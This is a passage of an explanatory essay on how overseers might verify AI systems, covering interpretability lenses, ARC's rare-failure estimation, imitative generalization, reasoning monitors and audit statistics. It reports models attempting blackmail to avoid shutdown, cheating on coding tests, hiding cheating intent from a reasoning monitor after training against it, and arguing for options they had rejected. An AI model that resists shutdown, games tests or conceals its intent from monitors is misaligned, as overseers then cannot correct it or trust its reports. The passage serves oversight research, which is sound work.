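The lens also exposed a weakness in ordinary testing. Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive about to shut it down. In its reasoning, it called the situation a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it identified the test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An overseer who relied on the original test would have missed this tendency, though the model still declined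 in most of the altered runs and often gave ethical reasons.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on two models with known faults. The first was Anthropic's model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved more widely. They gave it ordinary requests, such as writing a function to validate credit-card numbers, and read the lens just as the model began its reply. The lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's readout contained words describing a coding task. The second was the model from the Marks game. Its readout included "reward" and "bias" even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and these words never appeared in a comparison model's readout.

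In both cases the researchers knew which words to look for. An overseer would have to notice an unexpected word in a long list and work out what it meant, and the investigator in *AuditBench* often failed to do this. The words also don't prove that a model has a plan. In the cheating model, they appeared after it was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing unusual.

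Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, for several reasons.

- A model can do practised tasks without using the readable part. For instance, it can break lines at the right width without the lens showing a character count, although the count appears if someone asks for it.
- The lens has only single words or parts of words to work with, so it may miss an idea that takes a phrase to express.
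- A list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Detector", "off" and "attacker" could describe an agent that plans to disable a detector or one that has noticed an attacker doing so.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise.

The exception for practised tasks is the most serious for an overseer. Hubinger had warned that the harmful planning might happen during training and leave only a habit in the finished network. A defence agent that has switched off a detector thousands of times may do it as automatically as a language model inserts a line break. The bond-energy predictor has no vocabulary, so this lens doesn't work on it.

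### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect understanding of a neural network's current computation wouldn't reveal what it will do in a situation it has not been run on. Testing more inputs helps only if failures are common enough to turn up. If a million random tests produce no failure, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below three in a million. At that rate, a subroutine that handles a billion network connections could still fail 3,000 times.

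The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the failure rate from the network's structure rather than by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three chances separately with about three million samples in total, while waiting to observe the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

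The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose they are that a detector is off, that traffic is unusually heavy, and that an administrator is away. If training has produced an agent that switches the detector off whenever the other two hold, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. The overseer has to find that connection in the network before it can rely on the estimate.

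Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the plan in four steps.

1. Monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms in the network.
2. Turn these records into advice for an algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour.
3. Use the algorithm to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe on the inputs it is likely to meet.
4. Train the network to make that estimate small.

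The algorithm must never rely on the network behaving on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. A deceptive network could pass every test, so passing tests is no reason to expect good behaviour on other inputs. Any such reason must come from the network's internal structure.

ARC monitors training because the finished weights might be as unreadable as a deliberately scrambled program, but an observer could record their structure as it forms. Hubinger similarly requires that an overseer be informed about the whole training process.

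ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it. The overseer would then receive a trustworthy estimate of the risk without finding out what the network has learned. The estimate would be enough to reject a dangerous subroutine, but not to judge whether a particular firewall configuration is good.

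So far, the method works on untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies simple networks with random weights, in which each layer multiplies its input by the weights and replaces negative results with zero. The algorithm estimates the average output without running the network. It starts by describing the inputs with a bell curve, works out how each layer changes that distribution, and tracks the most important departures from a bell curve.

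For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm beat random sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation. They sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they were often slower in practice because nobody had optimized the code. They did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. For N = 10,000, that is a one-in-a-million event, which 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss.

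A random network contains no learned strategy that could hide a failure. Training creates the structure that the method is meant to find, and the algorithm's approximations may fail on that structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet.

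The plan also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* suggests building one from current AI systems, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. If that happened, even an accurate estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would be a poor guide to how often the subroutine does harm. ARC has ideas for this problem, but its published progress is on estimation.

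### Replacing the network with a readable hypothesis

Instead of trying to understand a network after training, an overseer could search for an explanation that people can already read. Christiano proposed a method of this kind in 2020, and Beth Barnes later described it under the name imitative generalization. The search looks for a written hypothesis z that a person finds plausible and that helps the person predict the data. For questions x₁, …, x_n with known answers y₁, …, y_n, it looks for the z that makes

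log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log P(y_n | x_n, z)

as large as possible. The person supplies both kinds of probability, by judging how plausible z is and by using z to predict each answer. Developers then have people use the best z to answer new questions and train a network to imitate them.

In the earlier example, a laboratory measured every fluorine compound on an old instrument. One hypothesis is that a nearby fluorine atom lowers the bond energy by 20 kilojoules per mole. Another is that the old instrument reads 20 too low. Both fit the measurements equally well, and an ordinary network might learn either one. A chemist who knows that the laboratory calibrated the instrument last year might consider the fluorine hypothesis a hundred times more plausible. This adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to its score, so the search chooses it. If the chemist knew that the instrument was faulty, the search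 would choose the instrument hypothesis instead.

The advantage over an ordinary predictor appears when the laboratory buys a new instrument. The chemist can use their knowledge to judge which hypothesis will hold, even though the old measurements can't settle it. The network that imitates the chemist also trains on answers to the new kind of question, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from the old ones.

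For a hard subject, z might have to be long enough to fill a library. No one could read it all, so an amplified overseer or a debate would have to judge its plausibility and apply it. A very strong search would then select the text that this judgement rates highest, which might be persuasive without being true. The search could also return a trained network's weights, with an instruction to run them, as its hypothesis. This would predict well, but an overseer who accepted it for that reason would again be trusting a track record. To prevent this, the overseer has to give such texts a low prior probability, even when no readable hypothesis predicts as accurately.

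Imitative generalization is therefore safest on problems with a short explanation that people can check, which are also the problems where it is least needed. Nobody knows how much of what networks learn can be explained this way.

Chess provides some evidence that people can acquire at least part of what a network has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's activations that corresponded to ideas in its play, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to another network using example positions. Four leading grandmasters then attempted positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

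Four players are too few to show how large the benefit usually is. They were also among the best in the world at a game people have studied for centuries. AlphaZero's strength was never in doubt, whereas an overseer would be learning from a subroutine that might be wrong. The players learned from examples and not from a written theory, so a grandmaster might come to choose AlphaZero's move without being able to say why it works. That would improve the grandmaster's play, but it wouldn't give an overseer an argument to check.

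### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to give an overseer a readable account with almost no extra work. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having a weaker model read the reasoning that a stronger model wrote while working on programming tasks. The weaker model caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions, because the stronger model often wrote that it intended to cheat.

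The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to. Because models can learn to defeat monitors in this way, an overseer who wants written reasoning to stay informative must not train against what it finds there. This is a real loss, since faults are easiest to see and correct in the reasoning.

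Even without such training, a model's written output may leave out some of what is going on inside it. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT", yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for the option as if it agreed.

Written reasoning is thus good evidence of a harmful intention when it reveals one, but much weaker evidence that none exists when it doesn't. It can still help an overseer decide where to inspect the network more closely.

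### What a clean inspection is worth

The same asymmetry applies to audits, as a rough calculation from the *AuditBench* results shows. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a subroutine has a harmful hidden behaviour. The overseer runs an audit that finds such behaviours 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a harmful behaviour falls only to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent success rate for the hardest models, the chance falls to 8 per cent. The audit would have to catch more than 99 per cent of harmful behaviours to bring the chance down to 0.1 per cent.

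Repeating the audit helps if the attempts succeed or fail independently, but not if they all miss the fault for the same reason. The success rates also come from faults that researchers implanted with narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults that arise more diffusely may be harder to find, and that nobody knows which of their models best resemble future ones. An overseer therefore can't confidently estimate its own audit's success rate for this calculation.

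None of these methods can support a claim that a large trained network contains nothing harmful. ARC's estimates come closest in aim because they would quantify failures that nobody has seen, but they aren't yet available for the networks an overseer would want to use. An imitated hypothesis could make the reasons readable, but only where a good readable hypothesis exists.

The compute and labor that interpretability requires are a smaller obstacle than its reliability. The *AuditBench* investigator stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, roughly a short book chapter or two, and the Jacobian lens adds little to the compute needed to run a model. ARC thinks finding an explanation might take as long as training the network, which would double the compute needed for training. Christiano was willing to accept a constant factor like this, and an overseer that uses a subroutine thousands of times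 can spread the work of explaining it over all those uses. Readable hypotheses could take much more work, since people or their assistants have to judge them, and some predictive accuracy may also be lost.

Delegating to the bond-energy predictor is still worthwhile under these conditions. The overseer has a short list of its possible faults, such as a dependence on the old instrument, and can check most of them with new measurements. One inspection can then cover every later prediction of the same kind.

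Trust in the network-defence agent is harder to justify. If developers build it from a language model, the overseer can question it, read its reasoning and use the lens, but the agent could also have learned a much wider range of harmful behaviours. Attackers change their methods, so developers would have to retrain it often and inspect each new version. Even if an inspection found nothing wrong, there would still be a substantial chance that the agent had learned to switch off a detector. The overseer could reasonably let such an agent propose changes to the firewall, but these inspections wouldn't justify giving it control of the detectors used to measure its success.
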